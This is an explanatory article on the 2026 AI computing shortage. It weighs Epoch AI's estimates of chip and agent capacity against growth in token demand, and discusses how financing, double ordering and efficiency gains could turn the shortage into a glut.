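In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market. Customers were still short of computing power despite this growth.

Measuring supply by how many calculations chips can do probably understates how much the supply for agents has grown. For every new token a model writes, the chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far. That record can be long when an agent is working through a large body of code, so memory speed matters more than calculation speed. Memory speed has improved especially quickly in newer chips. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold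 for computing power.

Demand seems to have grown faster still. In its May analysis, Epoch AI estimated that token volume was growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers, while capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. The following table shows how quickly such a difference in growth uses up spare capacity. For illustration, it starts with demand at half of supply, where demand means what customers would use if prices stayed the same.

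| Year | Supply growing 3.4-fold | Supply growing 4.6-fold | Demand growing tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| After one year | 340 | 460 | 500 |
| After two years | 1,156 | 2,116 | 5,000 |

Customers can't use more computing power than is available, so excess demand leads to higher prices, stricter limits or a switch to smaller models. Supply may be limiting Gemini's traffic in this way. The number of tokens that cloud customers processed through Google's models grew about four-and-a-half-fold in the year to October 2026, almost exactly as fast as Epoch's estimate of capacity for agents. The two figures measure different things, so the match could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if Google was selling about as much as it could serve.

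Epoch's own numbers, however, can be used to argue that the world had an enormous surplus of computing power. In May, Epoch estimated that the GB200 and GB300 GPUs sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight Chinese model, if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The newsletter Exponential View put total traffic across all providers at about 5 billion tokens a second. If that traffic had the same mix of input and output, it included fewer than 600 million output tokens a second, less than 3% of what the chips could produce.

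The surplus shrinks once the calculation includes how AI companies use their chips. Epoch thinks leading models such as GPT-5.5 are significantly larger than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training, which produce no answers for customers. Longer requests reduce the surplus most. With 128,000 tokens of input, the same GPUs could produce only 500 million output tokens a second, a fortieth as many. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Apple or Meta reportedly do, they alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

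In 2026, computing power was plentiful for answering short questions with a medium-sized model, but scarce for running large models as agents, which the leading companies were trying to sell, and for developing the next large models. Gemini Enterprise is one such agent product.

### How the shortage could become a glut

Chip shortages have turned into gluts before. Carmakers canceled chip orders early in the pandemic, then couldn't get enough chips when sales recovered. Many kinds of buyers responded by ordering the same chips from more than one supplier. Manufacturers expanded to meet the apparent demand and were left with factories they didn't need. The memory industry has gone through this so often that the number of large producers fell from more than 20 in the 1990s to three, according to CNAS.

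Google's deal could lead suppliers to count the same demand twice. Google is renting GPUs from SpaceX while it builds data centers for the same customers, and both SpaceX and Google's suppliers treat Google's demand as a reason to expand. When Google's data centers open, it can end the rental with 90 days' notice, leaving two sets of machines built to meet the same demand. Any temporary rental has this effect if the supplier plans on the customer staying.

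Google and Anthropic have less reason to double order than a company reserving chips, which can often cancel before delivery. They pay for GPUs that are already running, so holding capacity they don't need would be expensive. Chipmakers are also wary of overbuilding after the last glut. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, has said that he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real, and TSMC's slow expansion is one reason for the shortage.

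A second worry is that too much of the demand comes from two companies. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first gigawatt, for Anthropic, involved $35 billion. At that rate, 20 gigawatts would require $700 billion, while the two companies together were spending about $90 billion a year on compute in 2026. If either company fell behind or couldn't raise money, its suppliers would have many chips to rent to someone else.

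OpenAI and Anthropic may grow fast enough to meet these plans. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. One more year at those rates would take their combined spending to about $310 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue has also kept up so far, rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026. But this assumes the growth will continue, which the sceptics doubt.

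Funding for data centers could also run out before demand does. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *AI data centers*. Alphabet's capital expenditure did exceed its operating cash flow. These companies now need lenders and shareholders to pay for part of their expansion. The shortage would last longer if investors stopped funding new data centers, but those already under construction would lose tenants if investors stopped funding unprofitable AI developers.

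The effect of efficiency gains is the hardest to judge. Engineers keep getting the same quality from smaller models, and Epoch AI expects cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly. If a task comes to need a tenth of the computing power, the world will need fewer chips for it unless people do at least ten times as much of it. So far they have, partly because cheaper models make new uses worthwhile. This may not continue for every kind of work, and companies could eventually have as many AI agents as they can supervise.

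The shortage could quickly become a surplus, because supply can't slow down as fast as demand. In the last row of the table above, demand is more than twice the larger supply figure. If demand then stopped growing while supply kept rising 4.6-fold a year, supply would overtake demand in about seven months. Manufacturers would still be opening factories they had planned during the shortage.

### The latest evidence on supply

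Supply grew quickly in the autumn of 2026, but there was no clear sign that it had caught up with demand. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reported that Broadcom's AI chip revenue rose 221% in a year to $16.7 billion in its third quarter, and that the company expected $21.7 billion in the next. TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters, which was probably the most important change for Google because it suggests that the production problems of early 2026 had eased.

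Microsoft reported in October that revenue from its cloud business, Azure, had grown 48% to $33.2 billion, faster than investors expected. But the company spent $45.2 billion on capital projects after forecasting more than $50 billion, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. The lower spending could reflect weakening demand or late deliveries from suppliers. Late deliveries seem likelier, because Microsoft's signed but undelivered business had grown 73% in a year to $677 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026).

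Epoch AI also saw hints that growth in new computing power had slowed since 2024, though the change was too small to be statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin chips by the end of July. In a guide updated on November 18, Epoch AI still said demand exceeded supply.

If the shortage eased, rental prices would probably show it first, but in late November renting a B300 still cost nearly as much as Google pays per GPU. Rubin chips and more TPUs should reach data centers in large numbers in 2027. Wei expected TSMC to catch up that year, which is also when Google can first end its contract without cause. If computing power becomes plentiful then, Google will be able to rent the same GPUs for less, and SpaceX will have to lower its price or look for another customer.
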